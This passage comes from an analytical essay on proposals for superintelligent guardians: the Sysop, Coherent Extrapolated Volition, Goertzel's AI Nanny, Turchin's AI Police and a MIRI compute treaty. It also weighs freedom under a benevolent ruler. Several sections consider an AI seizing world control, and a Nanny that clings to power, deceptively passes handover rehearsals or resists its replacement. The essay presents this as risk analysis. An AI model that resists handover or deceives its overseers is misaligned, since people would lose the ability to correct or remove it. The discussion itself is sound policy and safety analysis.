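An example based on the work of the mathematician Alan Turing shows the difficulty. Suppose the Sysop has a checker that can examine any program and always report correctly whether running it would hurt someone. A citizen writes a program that first runs the checker on the program's own code. If the checker reports "harmful," the program stops. If the checker reports "safe," the program releases a poison. The report is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. A checker that never makes a mistake must sometimes give no answer. The Sysop then has to either forbid the program, along with many harmless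 ones that it also cannot verify, or allow it and accept some risk.

Atkins asked Sandberg for an example and said that the Sysop could find out what anything did by simulating it, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop. In theory he had a point. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, reports a proof that the difficulty arises only for computers with infinite memory. A computer with limited memory has a limited number of possible states, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But simulating it until then could take far too long to be useful. A memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

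Simulation would also raise a problem under the rule Yudkowsky had given Corwin. If the Sysop simulated a person in enough detail to learn whether he was dangerous, the simulation might itself be a citizen, and ending the test would kill it.

A better reply than the one Atkins gave, and one the scenario allows, is that the Sysop can let a program run and refuse the command that releases the poison, so it does not have to predict everything the program will do. This works only when an action is obviously dangerous at the moment someone attempts it. With a physics experiment whose effects are unknown, or the creation of a mind that might one day outwit the Sysop, the danger might become obvious only after it was too late to refuse.

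Yudkowsky had already faced a similar objection from Eugene Leitl, who asked how anyone could formally predict what the AI would become as it grew. In *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Yudkowsky (2000) answered that formal predictions were unnecessary. He could tell a skyscraper from a hut without predicting the movement of every molecule, and he could aim for an AI that was well inside the range of friendly ones. The Sysop could use the same method and approve whatever was clearly safe. But transhumanists wanted to do things nobody had done before, and many of these would not be clearly safe. Sandberg thought confining people to a known, finite set of possibilities went against the core of transhumanism.

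Bone (2001), in *Re: Sysop yet again*, quotes Atkins as saying that preventing 99.999 percent of bad things was a worthy goal, and that preventing even 10 percent would be worthwhile. That is true of ordinary murders, but Atkins wanted a Sysop mainly because a single malevolent superintelligence could kill everyone. A guardian that stopped only a tenth of malevolent superintelligences would not keep people alive for long.

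Jeff Bone, who otherwise wanted the institute to succeed, also objected that "safe" is a subjective judgment. The laser is an easy case because it would certainly damage the house. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the house is harder. The Sysop would have to decide how large a chance to allow, because allowing none would mean forbidding nearly everything.

### How much would the watching cost?

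Sandberg's other technical objection was that enlightened despots make bad rulers because they need to know what everybody wants, which no human can. An AI might manage it, but it would have to process about as much information as the whole society did. It would then be a large part of that society and would need watching too. Either growth would have to stop, or civilization would eventually use most of its resources to monitor itself.

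A simple model shows when this would happen. Let *k* be the computing power needed to monitor one unit of computing, and suppose the Sysop monitors itself as closely as it monitors everyone else. If the citizens use 1 unit and the Sysop uses *G*, then *G* = *k*(1 + *G*), so *G* = *k*/(1 − *k*). The Sysop's share of all computing, *G*/(1 + *G*), is therefore *k*. If monitoring something takes a tenth as much computing as the thing itself, the Sysop uses a tenth of civilization's computing power, and if it takes nine-tenths as much, the Sysop uses nine-tenths. If it takes just as much, no Sysop can be big enough to monitor both the citizens and itself.

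Atkins expected the overhead to be low. The Sysop would have to be as intelligent as the most intelligent citizen, but it would need to study each new thing only once and could then store a "recipe" for dealing with it. It could also send copies of itself to wherever people settled. He compared the overhead to what society already spends on electricity or government. Sandberg's message does not show that *k* must be close to 1, and recipes would certainly reduce it. But people trying to fool the Sysop would avoid anything it had seen before. Recipes would also soon be out of date for minds that kept redesigning themselves, as many Extropians hoped to do.

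Distant copies of the Sysop would have to act without consulting one another, because light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune and more than four years to reach the nearest star. When Leitl asked what would happen if the copies disagreed, Yudkowsky said he no more expected them to have conflicting motives than to come up with different laws of arithmetic. He may be right about their motives, but copies with the same motives could still make different decisions if they had different information.

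### "If not Sysop or total death"

In an earlier reply to Reason, Atkins had asked what the stable state was "if not Sysop or total death." Sandberg thought it dangerous to present these as the only realistic choices. He questioned the argument's assumptions that some technologies are instantly and thoroughly devastating and that the only protection is to limit them to as few beings as possible. He preferred a world that kept growing and changing, in which disasters happened but countermeasures emerged too. He called this a "self-organized critical state" and admitted it was messy and hard to analyze.

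The term comes from physics, where the standard example is a sandpile to which someone keeps adding grains. Most grains cause small slides and a few cause large ones, and only the size of the pile limits how large a slide can be. Sandberg's world might therefore occasionally have a disaster that engulfs all of civilization. Suppose, as an invented example, that a disaster kills at least a million people once every ten years. If disasters a thousand times as large are a thousand times as rare, one that kills a billion comes every 10,000 years. If they are only about thirty times as rare, it comes every 300 years. Sandberg gave no estimate. He suggested that spreading out might save at least some people, but Yudkowsky had told the list in 2000 that nobody could run far enough from a malevolent superintelligence.

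Atkins said he would object to a catastrophe that killed even 100,000 people. He also pointed out that minds would improve along with technology. Anyone less intelligent than the most intelligent individual could never be sure of surviving, because that individual might invent a weapon the others could not defend against. Atkins was eager to hear a better solution and thought Sandberg had as much to prove as he did. That is fair if they were only comparing their two proposals, but "Sysop or total death" implies that every alternative would fail, and finding fault with Sandberg's proposal does not rule out the others.

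The two disagreed less than they seemed to. A month later, in *Re: Questions about the Singularity*, Sandberg (2001) wrote that it would be right to intervene in conflicts to stop people from killing each other, but he did not think even a superintelligence would be entitled to force people to be more rational. A Sysop that only prevented killing would come close to what he accepted, though he would still have objected to a single guardian that nobody could replace.

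### A prediction, not a decision

Sandberg had warned that opponents would accuse transhumanists of wanting to build a computer to rule the world. Atkins replied that the institute had removed nearly every reference to the Sysop from its website months earlier. In December, Yudkowsky (2001) defended the idea again in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, writing that the Sysop Scenario was a prediction and not a decision. The institute would try to build a friendly AI, which would work out whether anyone needed a Sysop. If the AI learned that hell polises were impossible, or that no single entity could be trusted with so much power, it would choose something else.

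Yudkowsky thought people disliked the Sysop because they pictured a tribal chief who grants favors and meddles in everyone's business. Worley had suggested a "Unix" version, in which the system enforcing the rules is not conscious. Yudkowsky thought this version would frighten people less but was less likely to happen. He argued that a superintelligence with no wish to interfere could have motives as solid as a law of physics.

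The comparison with physics leaves out the Sysop's judgments. Unlike gravity, the Sysop would have to work out whether a simulated mind is a citizen and whether somebody really gave consent, and it would be only as reliable as those judgments. The programmers are also still responsible if the scenario is called a prediction, because switching on an AI that they expect to take control of the solar system is a decision that affects everyone else.

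In another message that day, Yudkowsky gave up trying to explain the idea and wrote, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." He did not say that the critics had changed his mind about what a friendly AI would do.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

An AI needs some basis for deciding whether the world needs a Sysop. In 2000 Yudkowsky believed that minds above a certain level of intelligence would see which moral decisions were objectively correct. By 2004 he no longer relied on this. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should find out what humanity would want under better conditions, and do that.

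Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky 
calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. He extends this idea to everyone and to much harder questions. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster," were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

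The AI would consider how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people hold it. A weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines a case in which our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. This might be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake, but it would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today.

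The programmers would have no more say than anyone else. If humanity's extrapolated wishes were that no AI should act on them, the AI would replace itself with something people preferred or shut itself down. Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point for asking humanity what it wanted. He was still changing his mind, and noted in the essay that parts of it had gone out of date within two days.

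This improves on the Sysop in one important way, because humanity's considered wishes would determine what rights people had. But it also removes a guarantee of liberty, since the Sysop, as Yudkowsky described it, would prevent only violations of rights. The new plan protects liberty only if people's extrapolated wishes favor it. Yudkowsky hoped for a small set of background rules that anyone could learn, with no attempt to manage individual lives. He left this out of the AI's initial instructions because it was his own guess about what people would want.

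The plan may also fail to satisfy someone like Worley. It makes preventing things easier than causing them, which protects people from an AI that wants to improve their lives, but Worley complained only about prohibitions. Yudkowsky did want broad prohibitions to need more agreement than narrow ones, and that would help. He also wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests. He was prepared to let an AI go further because he expected it to predict people much better than a politician can, but Fred would still have no way to check whether the AI was right.

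### "A God to rule over us all"

Robin Hanson objected to the plan for different reasons. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in late 2008, beginning with Hanson's essay about an imaginary company whose tools keep improving one another. Hanson thought such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, so he doubted that one project could get far enough ahead to take over the world, and he also thought it would be wrong to try.

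In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky rejected the description of his AI as "a God to rule over us all." The programmers would not give it their own values. He guessed that a good superintelligence would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, and vanish when people no longer needed it. He thought this was no more a god than the rule of nature that everybody ages and dies.

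Hanson replied in the comments that an abstract value is still a value, and that Yudkowsky was the one who wanted to give it to the AI. The world might be better off under such an AI, but many people would disagree and regard the attempt to build it as "an act of war against them."

Yudkowsky answered that this ignored the difference between fairness and greed. Someone who volunteers to divide a pie into three equal shares is not like someone who takes the whole pie, even if both do what they want. He said it would be absurd to call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. Another commenter pointed out that Washington had personally put down a rebellion by farmers who would not pay the new government's taxes.

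Yudkowsky is right that the two people with the pie differ morally. But the one who divides it fairly must first control it, and the others have to trust him until they receive their shares. Here the pie is the whole world, and the others could not take it back if he was wrong or dishonest. Hanson's point holds even if Yudkowsky's intentions were good, because people who could not verify those intentions would have reason to resist.

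The two also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson said that if the AI took two years to become powerful, and outsiders noticed it after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of." Secrecy might protect the project from attack, but it would also keep the people affected from objecting in time, which makes Hanson's comparison with an act of war more convincing.

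Yudkowsky hoped that the AI would eventually disappear, but by his own rules he could not program it to do so, because that would put his opinion ahead of humanity's. Ben Goertzel, who had written the portrait of the Extropians, later proposed an "AI Nanny" with a built-in fixed term.

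## A temporary guardian

People who would reject a permanent guardian might accept one that was meant to be temporary. Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) proposed an AI that would protect humanity for up to 200 years and then hand over power. Goertzel came to the idea reluctantly, since he hated bosses, bureaucracies and anything else that restricted his freedom. He compared the Nanny to government, which he also found offensive but necessary. He argued that Stone Age people could do without government because there were few of them and they had no very dangerous technology.

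### What the Nanny would do

The Nanny's main job would be to delay the Singularity, the point at which superintelligent machines would start to transform the world in ways no one can predict. Researchers would use the delay to work out how to make the Singularity go well. The Nanny would be more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to online and physical surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge number of robots. It would also be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes and other buildings.

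Its programmers would give it several built-in goals:

- to avoid changing these goals, or changing its own intelligence quickly
- to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food, water and housing
- to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- to avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance
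- to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals

In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) chose the figure of 200 years only for convenience. He also considers a Nanny with no end date, which would prevent the Singularity "eternally." Even with an end date, the Nanny would pass control of the world to a more intelligent AI, not back to people, and nothing in the plan limits how long that AI could rule.

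### Goertzel's five premises

Goertzel begins by claiming that nobody can practically halt the advance of technology. Like Drexler, he expects that if one country gave up a technology, its rivals would keep developing it. This is a good reason to doubt that one country could stop technology by stopping its own research, but a weaker reason to doubt that the leading countries could agree to stop one technology that frightened them all.

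Goertzel also assumes that individuals and small groups will be able to do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. Bostrom's "easy nukes" illustrate the same danger, and Hanson's complaint that nobody has data showing such a trend applies here too. Goertzel asks readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists, but he admits it is not obvious why they would.

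His next premise is that humans will be less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters. That depends on the technology. Someone might make a dangerous virus in a small laboratory, but training the most advanced AI takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. Human inspectors can also use computers, so even if people could not do the monitoring unaided, it would not follow that a machine should be in charge.

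Goertzel's fourth premise is that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a technology that could reliably bring about a good Singularity. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed this in a 2012 paper, arguing that making a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a fully friendly AI. The Nanny would have to understand what people value, predict what they would oppose, and keep its goals while accepting correction. A mistake could be disastrous because the Nanny would control the world's robots.

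Goertzel had already answered a stronger objection, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a friendly AI that kept improving itself. He found this "wholly implausible," because a self-improving AI would have to keep its goals through repeated redesigns. He is probably right, but the Nanny avoids only this problem, so Muehlhauser and Salamon could accept his answer and still say the two projects are almost equally hard.

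AI's development since 2011 makes his premise less convincing. He expected that programmers could write down an advanced AI's goals, as in his own research. He conceded that an AI copied closely from the human brain might be harder to turn into a Nanny if its designers barely understood how it worked. Modern AI has a similar problem. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says nobody can set those numbers by hand to give an AI a particular goal. Companies can train an AI to behave as though it has the right goals, but a Nanny would need to keep those goals for two centuries in situations its trainers had never seen.

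The last premise, that a permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable, is a value judgment. This is why Goertzel wants an end date. But 200 years is a long time, so someone who accepts the premise might reasonably object to the Nanny as well.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that the world has a problem and that a Nanny might be a feasible solution. Goertzel recognizes that to be a good idea, the plan must also be better than the alternatives, but he does not estimate how likely a Nanny is to go wrong.

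### His answers to critics

When critics said that a Nanny would require a world government, Goertzel replied, "OK, yes it would … sort of." Either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now. He thought both were conceivable, and expected governments to cooperate more readily once they understood the dangers. Hanson thought other countries would have reason to attack Yudkowsky's project, and they would have as much reason to attack a Nanny project if one party acted alone.

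Others worried that the Nanny would become a dictator. Like Yudkowsky, Goertzel answered that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology and need not apply to an AI. He also rejected an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that advanced AIs would tend to seek resources and power. He thought the argument applied to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, and the Nanny would have none.

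This answer overlooks that an AI could have a reason to keep power without being greedy. An AI that wants to abolish disease can do more with more power, whether or not it has rivals. If some diseases remained after 200 years, it would have a reason to stay in control. Its programmers would have to make the duty to leave more important than all its other goals.

Goertzel acknowledged other weaknesses in the plan. The developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them, though he pointed out that anyone who suspected this might torture them for the password. He thought an open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk. He answered only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny took control, when it would be too late to fix it.

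### Turchin's AI Police

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin accepts that a superintelligent Nanny would bring back all the problems of controlling a superintelligence. He describes a global surveillance state that would use narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks but has no general intelligence. His "AI Police" would look for terrorists and dangerous AI research, and would have monitoring tools in every research center that might be able to build a superintelligence.

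Turchin thinks an intelligence agency in the United States or China would be most likely to set this up. It would use narrow AI to get a decisive strategic advantage, for example by breaking every enemy code or finding every enemy missile. It would then take over the world, install the AI Police, and either ban advanced AI research or let it proceed slowly along a safe path. Turchin expects the advantage to last a year at most, so the agency would have to act quickly. It would also have to know it was ahead. In 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that it already knew the secret of the bomb, which left the Americans less certain of their lead. Turchin concludes that the agency would need to spy on everyone else before trying to take over.

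He calls the plan "dangerous but realistic" and says he is not recommending it. An agency that overestimated its lead could start a world war. He would much prefer countries to set up a committee at the United Nations to prevent global catastrophes, though he thinks the committee would still need the AI Police.

Replacing the superhuman AI with simpler tools makes the machines easier to control, but it puts people back in charge of them. Goertzel could argue that an AI need not share the human weakness for power, but that argument does not apply to the intelligence agency in Turchin's plan. Turchin warns that corrupt officials might use the system for their own profit, and that a centralized system often has a blind spot at its center. His plan also has no end date. A government that refused to develop better AI might fail to foresee new dangers, while one that did develop it would again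 face the problem of controlling it.

Turchin wrote in about 2018 that narrow AI was advancing while general AI lagged behind. The leading systems are now general-purpose, so a government that wanted AI Police today would probably use technology related to the kind it was trying to ban.

### Treaties to stop superintelligence

A treaty could delay superintelligence without putting an AI or a single country in charge. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on the computing used to develop AI, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much longer draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI is the renamed institute where Yudkowsky once hoped to build a friendly superintelligence. Its researchers now want governments to prevent anyone from building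 one until it is safe, possibly for decades.

Their draft bans AI training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times the upper limit. People could keep using existing AI, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun a company's calculations to check that it had described them honestly.

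The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable or easier to train in secret. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

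An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would make the major decisions by consensus. It would oversee a technical body that tracked chips and inspected facilities, and both countries would also use their own spies. Countries outside the treaty could not have large groups of AI chips. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, airstrikes. Baruch's 1946 plan proposed punishing violators in much the same way.

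The treaty would have no end date. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), its members would review it every three years, and a country could leave after giving 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips, and the remaining members could still attack it if it then tried to build a superintelligence.

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have since proposed national bans, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban, and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. It would also make it American policy to seek agreements with other countries against superintelligence. The ban would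 be permanent, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It covers AI that only matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it might apply to some existing systems.

| Proposal | What it would monitor | Who would do the monitoring | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Nearly everything, online and in physical places | A superhuman AI | Up to 200 years |
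| Turchin's AI Police | AI research and other sources of global risk | An intelligence agency with narrow AI | No set limit |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | AI chips, training and researchers | The United States, China and a technical body | No set limit |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | The most advanced AI systems | A new US federal agency | Permanent |

### Cheaper computing and wider policing

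The treaty seems much less intrusive than the Nanny, because large data centers are easy to find and most people do not own one. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that this would not last. He estimated from the human brain's computing power that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost around $1 million at the time. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. If that continued, the same training would cost about $1,000 after 20 to 30 years. Researchers also keep finding ways to train AI with fewer operations, often without much equipment. Barnett concluded that stopping AI for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, since the authorities would have to watch ordinary computers and suppress ideas that people could normally publish.

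Scher and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. The smallest group of chips that inspectors have to watch would shrink at the same rate. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to about half of one H100 after three years. An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so after four or five years inspectors would have to watch individual home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible, and consider it morally undesirable anyway.

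This is why they want to restrict research as well as chips. If the restrictions worked fairly well, and the computing needed fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, it would take 21 to 28 years for home computers to become dangerous. That might be long enough to make AI safe, but is far short of Goertzel's 200 years. Restricting research also means policing people who may need only an idea and an ordinary computer to break the rules. Interviewing 5,000 researchers is manageable, but watching tens of millions of people who know something about AI would be much closer to Bostrom's panopticon.

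Defenders of a pause replied to Barnett that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a police state, and that large data centers are no harder to control. This is a good reply as long as dangerous AI needs large data centers. Others said people would give up the pause before accepting totalitarian rule. They may be right, but then the pause would end when the policing became intolerable, even if no one had learned to make AI safe.

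*AI pause will likely backfire* goes further, arguing that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to such tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong argument against letting the race continue, but it is less helpful for choosing between their treaty and a weaker one that would need less policing.

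Barnett thought a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly about to happen, but in 2023 he saw too little evidence of such a catastrophe.

### Making an end date credible

Temporary restrictions sometimes become permanent. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany shut down some of its reactors for three months, and the shutdown became part of a plan to close all the country's reactors. A pause in AI might be especially hard to lift. *Pause For Thought* points out that computer hardware would keep improving while developers waited, so AI might advance suddenly once they could start again. A longer pause would therefore be more frightening to end. Scher and colleagues would reduce this problem by also restricting the development of better AI chips.

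A later Congress could repeal the ban in the American bill, even though it is written as permanent. Nobody could force Goertzel's Nanny to give up control on its end date. Goertzel compares it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees could not enforce a contract with their supervisor.

Only the Nanny's programming would hold it to its promise, and people could not test that properly in advance. A Nanny that intended to leave after 200 years and one that intended to stay might behave identically until the last day. People could ask the Nanny to rehearse, for example by giving up control of one country for a year. A refusal would be a useful warning, although people could do little about it. But a Nanny that wanted to keep power could pass every rehearsal, knowing that it would get the country back.

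The Nanny's goals might also conflict when it was time to hand over power. It would have a duty to prevent technologies that threatened its work, and the more intelligent AI meant to replace it could look like one of them. If most people had grown used to the Nanny and feared its successor, it would also have a strong reason not to step down. Goertzel suggested that if nobody had solved the problem of a safe Singularity after 200 years, people might restart the Nanny for another couple of centuries.

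A long term is risky even if the guardian is sincere at the start. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance each year that it becomes corrupt or somebody captures it. The chance of this happening at least once is about 10 percent over 20 years and 63 percent over 200. Keeping it below 10 percent over 200 years would require a yearly chance of about 0.05 percent. A shorter term reduces this risk, but it leaves less time to solve the problems that made a guardian seem necessary.

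An end date is more credible if other people keep enough power to enforce it. The Roman Republic gave dictators emergency powers for up to six months, and for centuries the dictators gave them up. Julius Caesar, who had won a civil war and had an army behind him, became dictator for life. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a related obstacle to treaties on advanced AI, which is that early promises to share AI's benefits are hard to enforce later. A country that makes such a promise while it needs its partners may have less reason to keep it once it has pulled far ahead.

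Scher and colleagues suggest two devices to discourage countries from leaving the draft treaty, though the treaty does not require either. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centers that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could have locks that stopped them from working unless several countries regularly renewed their permission. These locks could also limit a guardian's term. If its chips stopped working every year unless most countries renewed their permission, the guardian would need their consent to stay, and they would not have to force it out.

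This would work only if the guardian could not remove the locks, make its own chips or threaten the people responsible for renewal. A superhuman AI with robot factories could probably do all three. The locks would also give the guardian's enemies a way to disable it, and countries might refuse renewal to win unrelated concessions.

Someone also has to decide when the guardian's work is done. A fixed date is clear, but it might arrive before AI is safe. Scher and colleagues would rather wait for evidence, such as several years of success in solving the problems of controlling AI. Under their draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to lift the ban, so either could keep it in place. This protects against a hasty decision, but it also lets a government that benefits from the ban keep finding reasons to extend it. A treaty could instead expire unless its members voted to renew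 it, and it could leave the judgment about safety to a separate body with no power to enforce the ban.

Such arrangements are more plausible for a treaty than for the Nanny, because the United States and China would still have their own armies and could refuse to cooperate. But a guardian that other countries can force out, like an agency that voters can dismiss, does not have a decisive monopoly.

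## Whether people are free under a benevolent ruler

Suppose nobody can force a guardian out, but it never turns cruel or makes a serious mistake. Its subjects are safe and can do nearly anything they like. Whether they are free depends on what freedom is, which philosophers disagree about.

### Open doors and the doorkeeper

In a 1958 lecture, the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin described a "negative" kind of liberty, in which people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes held that a person is unfree only when something stops him from doing what he wants. Berlin pointed out that, by this definition, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin compared choices to doors and argued that all of them must be open, including the ones a person has no wish to go through.

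If freedom means non-interference, it does not depend on who rules. Isaiah Berlin accepted that individual liberty in this sense has no necessary connection with democracy. A dictator who left people alone might allow them more freedom than a parliament that often interfered.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, thinks Berlin's standard for freedom is too low. If all the doors are open but a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes, people go through only because he allows it. Pettit therefore defends freedom as non-domination, under which unchecked power to interfere with people makes them unfree even if nobody uses it. He takes the idea from the Roman republic, where a slave with a kindly master might do as he pleased all his life but still depended on the master's goodwill. Pettit sees the same dependence today where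 an employer can fire workers at will, or where the law gives a husband powers over his wife that she lacks over him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who gradually learns to read his master's moods and so gets into less trouble. If freedom is non-interference, he becomes freer each year, although his master's power stays the same. It also describes a colony whose imperial rulers hardly bother to govern it. In 1769, Joseph Priestley wrote of Britain's lightly governed American colonies that if the English could make the colonists pay one penny, "they may compel them to pay the last penny they have."

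Some philosophers reply that non-domination is just a more obscure name for security against interference. Suppose a democratic government has a 2 percent chance each year of wronging a given citizen, while an exceptionally kind master has a 1 percent chance of wronging his slave. If security against interference is all that matters, the slave is freer. Pettit would say that the citizen is freer, because the citizen can sue, protest or vote against the government, while the slave has no such recourse against his master. If he is right, engineers who made a guardian more reliable would improve people's lives without making them any less subject to a master.

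Non-domination can't be the only thing worth wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical community that regulates the smallest details of life by strict and well-known rules. Nobody there has arbitrary power, but few people would want to live there. Someone might reasonably want both few restrictions and no one with arbitrary power over them, and have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

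Berlin also described "positive" liberty, or self-mastery, which he distrusted because it lets rulers claim they are only making people do what they really want. He accepted that coercing people for their own good might sometimes benefit them, but denied that they remained free just because wiser versions of themselves would have agreed to it. His warning applies to Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition. If the AI gave Fred box B while he was still demanding box A, Fred would get his diamond, but neither Berlin nor Pettit would say the AI had respected his freedom.

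### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that, if people were lucky, superintelligent computers might decide to keep them as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even this lucky outcome would be a bad one. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's reasoning in order to criticize it. In simplified form it runs as follows:

1. People are free only if nobody holds unchecked power to interfere in their choices.
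2. A superintelligence would hold such power.
3. Benevolence would not remove this power, because the superintelligence could still interfere if it wanted to.
4. So people would be unfree under a superintelligence, even a friendly one.

Sparrow concludes that nobody should want a friendly superintelligence to exist. To reach that conclusion, he also has to assume that people should want to be free and that nothing else they would gain is worth more than freedom.

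The first premise of Sparrow's argument is Pettit's idea of freedom, which depends on what counts as "unchecked" power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedural account, on which power is checked if effective rules that everyone knows reliably control it, and a democratic account, on which the people subject to the power must control it themselves. A guardian that enforced a short list of published rules and could not break them might pass the procedural test, but it would fail the democratic one if people could not change the rules. Pettit and Sparrow both want the people affected to have control, so someone who finds the procedural account more convincing can reject Sparrow's first premise.

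Whether a guardian would make people less free also depends on how free they are now. By Pettit's standard almost nobody is completely free, since domination comes in degrees and many people live under dictators, violent husbands or employers they can't afford to leave. A guardian that protected people from all of these would free them from many masters, though it would become a new one. If it interfered only to stop violence, this could be a large improvement, even in republican terms, for someone who already lives under a cruel dictator, while a citizen of a working democracy would have more to lose.

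The second premise holds in the case considered here, because a guardian with a decisive monopoly could by definition overrule every rival. It is not true of every superintelligence. One with several equals might be unable to do as it liked, and one without access to weapons or factories might have little power at first.

Sparrow defends the third premise against the suggestion that a friendly AI might ask people what they wanted and then do it. He answers that people are free under a ruler only if they can stop the ruler when its reasons fail to convince them. Luck quotes him as saying that the ultimate check on governments is "the capacity of the citizenry to overthrow them." An AI that consulted everybody would still be obeying them by choice. Sparrow's standard is demanding, but ordinary governments can partly meet it because they depend on their people's cooperation.

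### What a defender of the guardian can say

One reply is that a guardian might be unable to want anything bad. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence's motives could be as reliable as a law of physics, and if he was right, it seems odd to say that people live at the mercy of its whims. Sparrow accepts that freedom would survive if a friendly AI "could not act against humanity's interests," but he doubts that anybody could build one and questions whether something with such limits on its desires would be an agent. Luck has a good answer to the doubt about agency, which is that most people are agents even though they are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun.

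Fixed motives would protect people from malice but, as with the Sysop, would not settle disputed cases. People would also need a way to confirm that the motives were fixed. The reply therefore works best when combined with the procedural account of freedom and applied to a guardian whose rules need very little interpretation. It does not work for a human ruler, because even a benevolent king can change his mind, and his heir may not be benevolent.

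Another reply is that people could keep a right to leave or to switch the guardian off. This would answer Sparrow by restoring the check he asks for. Pettit counts the right to divorce among the protections that make a spouse less dependent, and a right to leave a guardian's territory could work in the same way. But the guardian would have to be unable to withdraw the right, or people would still depend on its permission. Anyone leaving would also need somewhere to go beyond its reach.

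If five officials held a switch that could shut down the guardian, they could threaten to use it unless the guardian served them, and everyone else would depend on the five. A switch that needed a worldwide vote would spread the power more fairly, but it would be slow. The reply that people are free if they can remove their ruler also works for human rulers, and probably better, because elections and emigration have removed or weakened many of them. In both cases, the reply works only if the ruler gives up the monopoly.

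Luck himself replies that people should want "optimal" freedom rather than as much as possible, meaning as much as they can have while leaving a good ruler able to interfere when that is right. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilization that might become a threat. An AI that could never act against human interests would allow the attacks. A better AI would stop them, even though it would have to dominate humanity to do so.

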